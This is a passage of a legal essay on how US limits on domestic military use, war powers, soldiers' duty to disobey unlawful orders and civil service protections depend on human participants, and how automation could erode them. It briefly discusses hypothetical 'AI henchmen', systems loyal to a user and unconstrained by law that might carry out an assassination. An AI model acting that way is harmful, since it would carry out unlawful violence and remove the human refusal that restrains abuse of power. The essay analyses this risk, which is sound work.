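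The loan might not end the Army's role. Somebody has to repair the machines, correct their errors and update the list of people they look for. Section 274, also in the U.S. Code, allows Defense Department personnel to maintain equipment for the police. They may operate it for certain purposes, such as aerial reconnaissance in drug or immigration cases. For other purposes, they may operate it only if they do not participate directly in a law enforcement operation. Replacing a battery is maintenance, but an engineer who changes the threshold at which the system stops a suspect is arguably helping to decide who gets stopped. Section 274 covers "personnel" and not just "members", so it would apply to civilian engineers as well as soldiers. It may be the most useful of these provisions for a system that needs continual adjustment.

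### Emergency powers and the National Guard

The main exception to the Posse Comitatus Act is the Insurrection Act, a set of laws that Congress passed between 1792 and 1871. It lets a president use troops to put down an insurrection at a state's request, or to enforce federal law or protect civil rights without the state's consent. The president must first issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse.

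Congress worded these powers much more broadly than the limits on them. The president may use "such of the armed forces" as the president "considers necessary". Section 253 of Title 10, which comes from an 1871 law against the Ku Klux Klan, allows the president to use the militia, the armed forces "or any other means". A court would struggle to exclude robots from that phrase, although none has had to decide. The Insurrection Act would therefore probably authorise an automated force, but a rule about what a "member" may do would not restrain one.

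Presidents have so far needed willing people to use military force at home. In 1808 Thomas Jefferson sent regular troops to enforce a trade embargo in Vermont after the state militia proved reluctant to act against its neighbours. He still had to rely on people to carry out his orders. If a president could use machines instead, the main remaining limits would be legal.

Those limits are disputed. *The Insurrection Act, Explained* (Goitein 2022) calls the law vague but "not a blank check". *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly* (Braver and Desai 2026) argues from the Act's drafting history that it places substantial limits on the president. *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History* (Braver 2026) argues that courts must examine that history before deferring to a president who invokes the Act. These arguments concern when a president may act,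 so they would apply equally to soldiers and machines, but they can restrain a president only if judges act in time.

President Trump relied on a different statute in 2025. Section 12406 of Title 10 lets a president call National Guard members into federal service during an invasion or rebellion, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". In June Trump used it to send about 4,000 Guard soldiers to Los Angeles after protests against immigration raids. He also sent 700 Marines. California sued in *Newsom v. Trump*.

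In September 2025 a trial judge in that case held that the deployment broke the Posse Comitatus Act, because troops had set up perimeters, blocked traffic and controlled crowds. Evidence at the trial showed that soldiers' training had listed law enforcement tasks they must not perform, but commanders told them that a constitutional exception permitted several of these when they were protecting federal property or staff. The judge found no such exception, so a soldier who wanted to follow the law would have been misled about what it was. The Ninth Circuit suspended the judge's order two days after the ruling.

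In the more recent ruling, on 23 October 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that the decision to call up the Guard was probably illegal. Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment* reports that the panel was split and also found a violation of the separation of powers. Under the court's earlier test, summarised in its *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025), a president's decision must reflect a "colorable", or at least plausible, assessment of the facts and law "within a range of honest judgment". California's governor said in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026) that the court found the claim of a "rebellion" in Los Angeles failed even this test. Moore's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026) reports that the court refused to let the Justice Department drop its appeal.

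The ruling came 16 months after the call-up. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, considers it an important precedent but says it has little immediate effect, because the deployment had ended months earlier. A Supreme Court decision about Chicago had ended it.

In *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court refused on 23 December 2025 to let the president deploy the Guard in Illinois while the litigation continued. The majority thought that "regular forces" probably means the regular military. On that reading, a president can be "unable" to execute the laws with the military only where the military may lawfully execute them, which the Posse Comitatus Act normally forbids. The government had not identified any law that would have allowed it in Illinois. The Court was ruling on a preliminary request, so its interpretation was not final.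 Even so, the Posse Comitatus Act helped to end the deployments without anyone being prosecuted.

Another dispute, over the National Guard's deployment in Washington, DC, is still open. A federal appeals court heard arguments in October 2026, according to Scripps News' *Appeals court presses Trump administration on legality of DC National Guard deployment* (2026). By then Guard members had been patrolling the city for more than a year.

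The Guard cases arose partly because the president wanted more people. Section 12406 requires the orders to go through state governors, and California had a strong basis for suing because the dispute was over its own soldiers. A president who had enough patrol machines in the regular Army would not need to borrow any state's soldiers. *Trump v. Illinois* would then matter mainly for what it implies about the Posse Comitatus Act, and the government would reply to a challenge under that Act that machines are only equipment.

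### "Troops or armed men" at the polls

Section 592 of Title 18, which dates from 1865, makes it a crime for anyone in the civil or military service of the United States to order, bring or keep "any troops or armed men" at a place where an election is being held, unless they are needed to repel armed enemies of the country. The penalty is up to five years in prison and a ban on holding federal office. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the troops frightened anyone away from voting.

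This rule depends on people more directly than the Posse Comitatus Act does. The section still covers the person who gives the order, but an armed robot outside a polling station is not a man, and it is odd to call it a troop. California could argue that the section's later phrase "such force" shows that Congress meant armed force in general. A defendant would answer that "such force" only refers back to the troops and armed men, and that criminal statutes should be read narrowly. No court has ruled on the point, and the defendant's reading is the more natural one.

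Partial automation may be enough to avoid this section. The section clearly applies if armed guards accompany the robots. But if the operators are in another state, there are no troops or armed men "at" the polling place, even though several people are closely controlling the machines. Prosecutors could use other laws, such as section 594, which makes it a crime to intimidate voters by any means, but they would have to prove intimidation, probably after the election.

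Section 593 forbids officers and members of the armed forces to interfere with elections. Mirasola thinks it clearly does not cover Guard soldiers on a federal mission under state command. He believes section 592 does cover them but is ambiguous enough for a determined president to exploit. If it is unclear which human soldiers these sections cover, it is probably also unclear how they apply to machines.

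### Hostilities without American casualties

The War Powers Resolution is the clearest example of a limit that shrinks as people leave the work. Congress passed it in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to regain some control over decisions to fight. A president who introduces "United States Armed Forces" into "hostilities", or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, must report to Congress within 48 hours. The forces must stop fighting 60 days after the report was due unless Congress approves, although the president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely.

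The resolution does not define "hostilities". In 1975, lawyers at the State and Defense Departments told Congress they understood the word to mean that American units were actively exchanging fire with enemy units. Under this definition, an attack in which only one side can shoot may not count as hostilities.

President Obama's administration used that leeway in Libya. American forces began bombing on 19 March 2011, and Obama reported to Congress two days later, so the 60 days ran out on 20 May. By then NATO had taken command, and the United States was supplying refuelling and intelligence, attacking air defences and carrying out occasional Predator drone strikes. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that these operations were not "hostilities" because the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, the conflict was unlikely to escalate, and the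 United States was using limited means. There had been no American casualties and no ground troops. The operation continued without Congress's approval until 31 October, more than five months past the deadline.

The acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel and the Defense Department's top lawyer both reportedly thought that the resolution applied, but Obama accepted Koh's view. In April 2011 the Office of Legal Counsel had advised that a president needs Congress's approval under the Constitution only for a "war", which typically involves "exposure of U.S. military personnel to significant risk over a substantial period". An attack that puts no Americans at risk could therefore avoid both the resolution and the constitutional requirement, as the executive branch interprets them.

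In 2025 President Trump's administration relied almost entirely on the argument that US forces faced little risk, which had been one of four reasons given in the case of Libya. On 2 September US forces began destroying boats in the Caribbean that they said carried drugs, and they later extended the strikes to the Pacific. By the time the 60 days ended in early November, the strikes had killed more than 60 people. The head of the Office of Legal Counsel, T. Elliot Gaiser, told members of Congress that the deadline did not apply. An official explained that the strikes came largely from drones launched by ships too far away for the boats' crews to harm any American.

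The government had some basis for this reading. The resolution refers to introducing armed forces and allows extra time when their safety requires it. Congress wrote it during the Vietnam War, after tens of thousands of Americans had died. If its purpose was to stop presidents from sending soldiers to be killed without approval, a strike that endangers no American soldiers falls outside that purpose.

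But the House committee that drafted the resolution chose "hostilities" because it considered the word broader than "armed conflict", and said that it could include confrontations in which nobody had fired. Louis Fisher, a scholar of war powers who testified at the same Senate hearing as Koh, pointed out that under Koh's argument a country with far superior weapons could destroy another without ever being in hostilities, provided that the victim could not hit back. In the case of the boat strikes, the Trump administration also contradicted itself. It told Congress that it was in an armed conflict with the drug cartels, which it used to justify killing the crews, but claimed that the strikes did not trigger the resolution's time limit.

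Fisher's objection is the stronger one. A one-sided attack can still provoke retaliation, draw the country into a longer war and kill large numbers of people, and these are all reasons for a legislature to vote on it. But the executive branch has not had to win this argument in court, because judges have generally refused to hear suits by members of Congress over the resolution, including one about Libya. In October and November 2025, the Senate also voted down attempts to stop the boat strikes.

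Drones are only partly to blame, because presidents have avoided the 60-day limit in other ways. In 1999 the United States bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, mostly with piloted aircraft, and the Clinton administration argued that Congress had approved the campaign by paying for it. Enforcement was already weak, but remote weapons gave presidents a legal argument that becomes more persuasive as the weapons take more people out of danger.

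Congress had tied its role to soldiers' exposure to danger, and remote control was enough to remove that exposure. Drone crews can still refuse orders, but the resolution's reach would shrink in the same way even if all of them were willing to do so. An autonomous weapon system would add little to the argument about risk, but it might support the further claim that a president who sends only machines has not introduced any "armed forces" at all. The reply is that the armed forces are organisations that own and command the machines, so sending their weapons to attack a country introduces the armed forces. No court has considered either claim.

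### Troop numbers and army money

Congress also limits the number of people in the armed forces. Each year it sets an "end strength" for every service, which is the maximum number of personnel the service may have on the last day of the fiscal year. For 2026 the figure for the active-duty Army was 454,000. The cap keeps a president from quietly building a much larger army, though Congress never intended it to prevent domestic repression. But machines do not count toward the cap, so it would not stop the Army from replacing 50,000 soldiers with machines, or from keeping all 454,000 and adding machines.

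Congress can cap substitutes for soldiers as well as soldiers themselves, if it anticipates them. In 2000 it limited the US anti-drug programme in Colombia to 500 military personnel and set a separate limit of 300 on civilian contractors, who could otherwise have done much of the same work. Four years later it raised the limits to 800 and 600. Neither limit covered the number of aircraft or sensors the United States could send.

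The oldest limit of this kind is in the Constitution. Congress may "raise and support Armies", but it may not fund them for more than two years at a time. The framers feared a permanent army that a ruler could turn on the public. Alexander Hamilton argued that the clause would force Congress to debate at least every two years whether to keep an army. The Constitution sets no such limit for the navy, which was harder to use against people on land.

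The clause's text would cover an army of any kind, but the executive branch has long read it more narrowly. In 1904 the attorney general advised that it covers money for raising and supporting armies in a strict sense, not money for the weapons and other means an army uses. A later attorney general applied the same reasoning to aircraft in 1948. Congress now routinely makes money for buying weapons available for three years, but money for soldiers' pay for only one. Replacing soldiers with machines would therefore move spending out of the category the clause covers. The distinction made sense when weapons were useless without soldiers to carry them. If machines made up the army, the distinction would remove most of the clause's effect, though no court has endorsed or rejected that result.

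The two-year rule is not applied very strictly, even for soldiers. In 2025 Congress provided $1 billion, available until September 2029, for sending military personnel to the border and related work, as Mirasola describes.

A machine force would still need money from Congress, because the Constitution forbids the Treasury to spend anything Congress has not appropriated. Funds that expire after a year pay for most fuel, repairs, computing and software support, so Congress could halt much of an automated army by refusing to renew them. Withholding money works more slowly than a soldier's refusal. A president can veto a bill that cuts off the money, but cannot use the veto if Congress lets the funds expire without passing a bill.

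## The duty to disobey unlawful orders

A soldier can refuse an order on the spot, but American military law requires this only when the order is obviously illegal. A soldier who refuses any other order may have to wait for a trial to find out whether the refusal was a crime.

### What a soldier must obey

The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a handbook for lawyers who counsel soldiers, collects the main provisions on obeying orders from the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the statute that defines military crimes. Article 90 punishes anyone who wilfully disobeys a "lawful command" from a superior commissioned officer, by death in the most serious wartime cases. Articles 91 and 92 extend the duty to obey to sergeants' orders and general regulations. Soldiers who refuse together risk more than one who refuses alone, because under Article 94 refusing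 orders "in concert with any other person" is mutiny if the aim is to override lawful military authority, and mutiny can carry the death penalty even in peacetime.

The Code does not define "lawful". In a case about a dog handler at Abu Ghraib, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces (2010) said a lawful order must come from someone with authority to give it, tell the soldier to do or not do a specific thing, and relate to a military duty. The Military Law Task Force's *Illegal Orders FAQ* (2025) adds that an order is unlawful if it conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, and that a military judge decides whether an order is lawful.

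A judge decides whether an order was lawful only after the soldier has obeyed or refused it. Until then, an order to perform a military duty is presumed lawful, and a soldier disobeys it "at the peril of the subordinate", a phrase from the Manual for Courts-Martial that the Navy-Marine Corps Court of Criminal Appeals repeated in *United States v. Hayes* (2025). The presumption does not cover a "patently illegal order, such as one that directs the commission of a crime".

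Soldiers who obey an unlawful order can usually plead that they were following orders, unless they knew the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. For war crimes, the Defense Department's Law of War Manual says troops must refuse clearly illegal orders, such as orders to fire on shipwrecked people or kill defenceless prisoners. But it also says subordinates need not screen orders for "questionable points of legality".

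| The order is | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No crime | A crime, however sincere the soldier's doubts |
| Unlawful, but not plainly so | A defence, unless the soldier knew | No crime if a judge later agrees that the order was unlawful |
| Manifestly unlawful | A crime, with no defence of superior orders | No crime, and the law requires the refusal |

In the middle row, obeying is nearly always safe and refusing is risky. Most illegal orders to use troops at home probably belong there. An order to shoot peaceful protesters would be manifestly unlawful, but an order to detain them might not be. A sergeant told to detain them may not know whether the crowd was violent an hour earlier, or whether the president has invoked the Insurrection Act. In Los Angeles in 2025, commanders told soldiers about a legal exception that a trial judge later found did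 not exist. A Lawfare article advises soldiers with serious doubts to ask a military lawyer unless they have to act at once, but they are likely to need the advice most when they do.

The oath gives soldiers a reason to refuse unlawful orders but little help in deciding when to refuse. Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 21* notes that American officers and civilian officials swear to support and defend the Constitution rather than to serve a head of state. Enlisted soldiers swear this too, but unlike officers, they also promise to obey the president and the officers over them, in accordance with regulations and the Uniform Code of Military Justice.

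### My Lai and the Nuremberg rule

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of the platoons, testified that his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had ordered them to kill everyone there. Medina denied it. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 people and of assaulting a child of about two with intent to murder.

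Calley's lawyers argued on appeal that the jury should have judged him by a lower standard, that of a person of "the commonest understanding". The U.S. Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in *United States v. William L. Calley, Jr* (1973). Judge Quinn wrote that the choice of standard made no difference, because even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam must have known that he could not kill infants and old people under his control.

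Chief Judge Darden, dissenting in *United States v. Calley*, argued that the "ordinary sense" test was too strict for combat because it exposes soldiers to serious punishment when their training has made them eager to obey, and allows the conviction of soldiers who lack ordinary sense. The facts of My Lai make this a poor argument for acquitting Calley, but the difficulty is real, because an army spends months teaching recruits to obey instantly and then expects them to recognise, under fire, the rare order that they must not obey. Time's *The Clamor Over Calley* reported during the case that soldiers who refused orders rarely succeeded in defending themselves by arguing that the orders were illegal.

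The punishment was mild in the end. The court-martial sentenced Calley to life. The commanding general at Fort Benning cut this to 20 years, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit recounts in *Calley v. Callaway* (1975), and the Secretary of the Army later halved it to 10. President Nixon had ordered Calley's release from the stockade a day after the sentence, and Calley spent about three years in custody, mostly confined to his quarters. A separate court-martial acquitted Medina, and nobody besides Calley was convicted of the killings.

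International law has a similar rule. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, ruled out superior orders as a defence but let the judges consider them in sentencing. In 1950 the United Nations' International Law Commission restated the principle that an order does not relieve a person of responsibility, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

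Article 33 of the International Criminal Court's statute, adopted in 1998, is somewhat more lenient. It allows the defence only if the accused was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The statute treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so the defence matters mainly for war crimes. The United States has not joined the court. Some countries give soldiers more grounds to refuse orders. German orders, for example, must respect human dignity and serve a military purpose, according to Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*.

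### When the whole deployment is unlawful

These rules concern particular acts, such as shooting a prisoner. They help a soldier much less when each task is ordinary but the operation as a whole is illegal.

In 1995 Michael New, an American army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia on his uniform for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia. He argued that President Clinton had no legal authority to send him there. Senior Judge Toomey of the Army's appeals court writes in *United States v. New* that the trial judge barred New from presenting the jury with evidence against the president's legal justification for the mission. The jury convicted New of failing to obey a lawful order, and he received a bad-conduct discharge.

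In *Reforming Military Obedience*, Nohle argues that cases like this let presidents exceed their legal powers. International law forbids wars of aggression, and the Constitution gives Congress a say in decisions to fight. But a soldier deciding whether an order is lawful can in practice consider little beyond the rules against atrocities. Nohle asks whether American soldiers could have a duty to invade Greenland, the territory of a NATO ally that poses no threat to the United States. Under the present rule they might, as long as they committed no atrocities. International criminal law does not fill this gap, since only political and military leaders can commit the crime of aggression.

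There are good reasons not to ask a private to judge whether a war is legal. Soldiers in the same unit would reach different answers, and courts often decline to decide. When courts do decide, the ruling may come too late to help the soldier. A California Guard member who had refused to report in June 2025 could have faced a court-martial long before the Ninth Circuit ruled on the call-up.

Automation would therefore remove little protection against unlawful deployments, because the duty to disobey hardly covered them to begin with. It removes much more in the case the duty covers best, when an armed person can see that the people they would be attacking are helpless.

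### Immune presidents and exposed subordinates

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for exercising core constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and no immunity for private acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that a president who ordered the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival would now be immune. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, accused the dissenters of fearmongering but did not explain how prosecutors could charge a president who gave that order. Lawyers still disagree about whether prosecutors could do so.

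The SEALs would have no such immunity. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that the SEALs would have a legal duty to refuse whether or not the president could be prosecuted. It quotes Goldsmith, who calls the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates "a very powerful check on executive branch officials".

This answers part of Sotomayor's worry, but fear of prison now restrains only the subordinates, when it used to restrain the president too. If AI systems did the SEALs' job, that remaining restraint would also be gone. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan call AI systems that are loyal to their user and unconstrained by law "AI henchmen", and argue that a team of them might carry out an assassination that, they hope, no human soldier ever would.

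Pardons weaken the check even while the team is human. A president can pardon any federal crime, including a military one, as soon as someone has committed it. The president cannot pardon a crime in advance but can promise to pardon it afterward. *Trump v. United States* makes it very hard to prosecute a president over the use of the pardon power. In 2019 President Trump pardoned Clint Lorance, an army lieutenant serving 19 years for the murder of two Afghan men whom his soldiers had shot on his orders. The same day he pardoned Mathew Golsteyn, an army major awaiting trial for murder.

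A president can pardon a whole group with one proclamation, so a large number of offenders is no obstacle. Trump did this in January 2025 for most of the roughly 1,500 people charged over the 2021 attack on the Capitol. The main difficulty for soldiers is trusting the promise of a pardon, because nobody can enforce it and the president may change their mind or leave office before the investigation starts. A federal pardon also does not stop a state from prosecuting a murder on its territory, although federal officers can claim immunity for acts they reasonably thought their duties required. These doubts would probably deter a random platoon more than they would deter a few loyalists who know the president personally, and partial automation could reduce the team to those loyalists.

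### The dispute over the 2025 video

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or worked in intelligence posted a video addressed to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, said, "You can refuse illegal orders." Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that President Trump accused them of "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!"

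Kelly's sentence was accurate, and even cautious, since soldiers must refuse clearly illegal orders. The critics' stronger complaint was that the video named no particular order. A soldier who took the video as permission to refuse any order that seemed doubtful could go to prison.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead accused Kelly of calling lawful operations illegal and counselling troops to refuse orders connected with them. His letter of censure on 5 January 2026 relied on months of public statements in which Kelly had criticised the National Guard deployments and the strikes on suspected drug boats. Hegseth began proceedings that could have reduced Kelly's retired rank and pension, and warned of possible criminal prosecution. Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon’s Empty Case Against Mark Kelly* replies that Kelly had clearly spoken of illegal orders, not lawful ones.

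The underlying dispute was about which orders were illegal. Kelly had told CNN that a second strike to kill survivors of a boat attack "seems to" be a war crime, and that he would have refused to carry it out. News reports said that US forces had carried out such a strike on 2 September 2025, against people clinging to the wreckage. The administration maintained that the strike was lawful. But the Pentagon's manual lists firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order, so if the reports were right, Kelly's view matched the manual.

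Attempts to punish the six had failed or stalled by the following spring. A Washington grand jury refused to indict them in February 2026. Two days later, Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked the proceedings against Kelly. He found in *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026) that the proceedings probably violated the First Amendment, because no court had applied the tighter limits on serving soldiers' speech to retired soldiers. The government appealed, as OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment* (2026) reports. The appeals court heard the case in May, and its judges seemed to favour Kelly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*. The government's lawyer argued at the hearing that a retired officer who wants none of the obligations of military membership must give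 up the benefits.

Leon's reasoning protects retired officers, but it would do little to protect a serving officer who gave troops the same message, even though soldiers are most likely to ask serving officers whether an order is lawful.

### Who owes the duty when a machine acts

Suppose the Army now carries out the president's detention order with its patrol system of drones and ground robots, supervised by a dozen soldiers. The machines have no duty to disobey. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan observe that the law places duties on persons, so under current law, saying that an AI system should follow the law makes no more sense than saying that a cow should. The duty to disobey remains with the people still involved in carrying out the order.

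Automation barely changes the commander's position. A general who receives the order from the defense secretary still has the same duty to refuse, and probably has more time and better legal advice than a sergeant on the street.

The operator has the same duty but may know too little to fulfil it. If software reports a damaged boat as "target not destroyed" and recommends another strike, an operator who can see two men in the water should recognise an illegal order, but one who sees only the recommendation may have no reason to suspect anything. The superior-orders defence would then probably succeed. Walker-Munro, in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, argues that soldiers must therefore learn how these systems reach their recommendations, and that commanders must give them ways to check the output, such as separate surveillance. He thinks the duty survives automation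 but will "mutate" into a duty to verify. The advice is sensible, but an operator with four seconds to approve a strike cannot follow it.

Most programmers of these systems are civilians working for contractors, and military law covers civilians only in limited circumstances. They can resign without committing a crime, which makes refusal easier for them than for a soldier. But they may have written the software years before anyone thought of using it on protesters, when there was no unlawful order to refuse. To convict a programmer as an accomplice, prosecutors would have to prove that the programmer knew about the crime and meant to help. An engineer who loads the list of protesters on the morning of the operation, however, might well know enough to have to refuse.

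The person maintaining the drones may be a soldier ordered to charge batteries and replace rotors. Those orders look lawful, and the Law of War Manual allows subordinates to presume that they are. A mechanic who has heard what the drones are for could refuse, but would face much the same difficulty as Michael New, because the order is for an ordinary task within an operation that may be illegal.

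One strong argument is that existing law is enough, because responsibility moves up to whoever deploys the machines. A general who deliberately uses a robot to kill a prisoner has committed murder, just as if the general had used a rifle. The general cannot blame an overeager lieutenant, and the system's logs may be better evidence than the conflicting memories at Calley's trial. Concentrating blame on one person could even make that person more careful.

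The argument is weaker when the commander gives a general instruction and the machine does something worse. If a general tells the system to clear a square and it kills people who are trying to surrender, prosecutors have to show what the general intended or knew. International law can hold commanders responsible for crimes they should have known their subordinates were committing. But a machine cannot form a criminal intention, so there may be no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. A court could instead treat deploying the system as reckless, which would be easier if it had made similar mistakes before. Even when all the subordinates are human, commanders are not automatically held responsible for what they do, as Medina's acquittal shows.

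Moving responsibility up the chain of command also moves it towards the people the law is least able to punish. With partial automation, the person who deploys the system might be a general the president chose for loyalty and can later pardon. With full automation, it could be the president, whom *Trump v. United States* may shield entirely from prosecution. The person at the top would then be morally responsible but difficult to hold accountable in court.

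Even a reliable prosecution comes after the harm. Calley was convicted three years after My Lai, and the final military appeal took nearly three more. The threat of punishment can prevent a crime only by persuading someone to refuse beforehand, and every person a machine replaces is one fewer to persuade. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add that public servants should not feel free to break the law as long as they accept the penalty. They note that courts prefer to order a stop to constitutional violations rather than compensate the victims later.

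One duty in the law of war could still apply after a machine has set off. Those in charge of an attack must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Grimal and Pollard argue that this duty to take precautions may eventually require commanders to use machines that question human orders, and to respect the machines' refusals. For now, the duty depends on a person watching closely who can still call the machine back. It also applies only in armed conflict, so it would not help the protesters in the square.

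## Civil service protections and personal liability of officials

A soldier who wrongly refuses an order can go to prison, but a civilian official usually risks only losing their job. American law therefore protects refusal in the civil service mainly by protecting employment. Officials who obey unlawful orders can also be prosecuted or required to repay money they allowed to be paid from the Treasury.

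### Refusing, reporting and staying employed

Section 2302(b)(9)(D) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code forbids managers to punish a federal employee for refusing an order "that would require the individual to violate a law, rule, or regulation". Timothy Rainey, a State Department official, had refused to make a contractor rehire a subcontractor because he thought the order broke procurement regulations. He lost his case in 2016, when the Federal Circuit, which hears most appeals in federal employment cases, ruled that the provision covered only orders to break a statute. Congress responded in 2017 by adding the words "rule, or regulation".

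Paragraph (b)(8) protects an employee who reports information that the employee "reasonably believes" is evidence of a violation of law, an abuse of authority, gross waste or a serious danger to the public. The employee can report to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or, if the information is not classified and no statute forbids its release, to a journalist. An employee who reports in good faith but is wrong about the law is still protected. The paragraph on refusal lacks the "reasonably believes" wording, so an employee, much like a soldier, may have no protection after refusing an order that turns out to be lawful.

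Complaints under both paragraphs go to the Office of Special Counsel, an agency separate from the employer. It investigates and can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board, a kind of employment tribunal, to reverse the punishment. If the Office declines to act or takes more than 120 days, the employee can take the case directly to the Board. The employee must show that the refusal or report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway.

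Protection from political dismissal makes these rights usable. An agency that wants to dismiss a tenured employee must give its reasons in writing and defend them before the Board if the employee appeals. A manager who wants to fire a tax examiner for refusing an order has to find another cause and prove it. An employee without tenure may be given no reason, and then has to prove a bad motive from documents that the employer holds.

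### Schedule Policy/Career

On 3 June 2026 President Trump removed tenure from about 8,000 career employees by moving them into Schedule Policy/Career, a new category for posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that the statutes already exclude such posts from appeals to the Board and from section 2302. The transferred employees therefore also lose the statutory protection for refusing and reporting.

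OPM (2026), the government's personnel office, says agencies will enforce the same prohibitions themselves, and has given them a model policy against retaliation. Defense One (2026) reports that whistleblower complaints will go to the employing agency's general counsel. The general counsel advises the agency's leadership, who may be the subject of the complaint.

*Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) examines the order's 229-page list of more than 4,800 positions. Nearly all are at or above the top of the ordinary pay scale. The Treasury is among the five departments with the most transfers, and the White House budget office transferred 137 positions in a workforce of 518. Many of the posts concern procurement, personnel and budgets, and the list also includes lawyers and epidemiologists. The administration first expected to move about 50,000 people. Bednar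 suspects that it started with senior posts to help it win in court and will add others later, which is plausible but unproven.

The June order calls the change "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President". But the transfer makes it easier to fire managers who refuse to break the law, as well as those who stall lawful policy. Unions and public service groups combined their challenges in a Maryland federal court in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions Re-up Suit Against Trump Rule for Federal Worker Firings* (2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump* lists the case as ongoing.

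Eight thousand people are about 0.4 percent of the civil service. At present, a manager without tenure still needs tenured staff to carry out an order, and any of them can refuse. If AI agents do the staff's work, the manager may be the only person involved. The schedule would then cover a much larger share of the people whose refusal matters, even if the president added no one to it.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

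In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot stop a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of many independent agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court left open how far Congress may protect "inferior officers", who exercise some legal authority under a superior's supervision. The ruling may eventually affect ordinary civil service tenure as well.

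Its most immediate effect on refusal is to weaken the Board, which hears employees' cases. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, report that the day after the decision the Court declined to hear an appeal by the Board's dismissed chair, leaving in place a ruling that presidents may dismiss Board members at will. The Board has stopped calling itself independent, and the administration has moved the lawyers who draft its decisions into Schedule Policy/Career. A separate rule lets OPM order the removal of employees it considers unsuitable and hear their appeals itself, according to AFGE (2026), a federal employees' union that sued over the rule in August.

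The administration has also dismissed people by citing only Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power. They include Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor whose father Trump had fired as FBI director. In *Comey v. DOJ* (2026), the government argued before the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York that she had to take her case to the Board. But the Board's two remaining members have held that it cannot hear Article II cases brought by anyone the agency can describe as an inferior officer. The judge let her sue in court, and on 26 October 2026, 15 months after she lost her job, he ordered her reinstatement with back pay (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*).

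Another judge ruled in July for Mary Comans, the dismissed finance chief of the federal disaster agency, FEMA. He relied on *United States v. Perkins*, an 1886 decision that lets Congress restrict the dismissal of inferior officers, and held that it still applies after *Slaughter*. In June the full Federal Circuit took the unusual step of agreeing to hear another case (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In December a judge allowed a dismissed immigration judge's suit to proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

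If the Supreme Court abandons *Perkins*, employees will lose job protection as they gain legal authority. Baker and colleagues point out that Comans supervised some 450 people and a $45 billion budget, but neither made her an officer. A regulation that let her approve certain disaster costs probably did. Automation is likely to replace the people who prepare such decisions before those who sign them, so it would tend to leave in place the officials with the weakest job protection.

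### Laws that name an officer or employee

Several statutes that guard against abuse of tax and spending powers rely on individual officials. Section 7217 of the tax code, passed in 1998, makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, their staffs and every cabinet secretary except the attorney general to "request, directly or indirectly, any officer or employee of the Internal Revenue Service" to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. The narrow exceptions include forwarding a taxpayer's own written request. An IRS employee who receives a forbidden request must report it to the Treasury's tax inspector general. Making such a request or failing to report one carries a penalty of up to five years in prison.

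The Antideficiency Act protects Congress's control of federal spending by barring an "officer or employee" from spending or committing more money than Congress has provided, or committing money before Congress provides it. A knowing and wilful violation is punishable by up to two years in prison. Prosecutors appear never to have won a conviction under the Act, but agencies must report each violation to Congress and can suspend or dismiss whoever was responsible.

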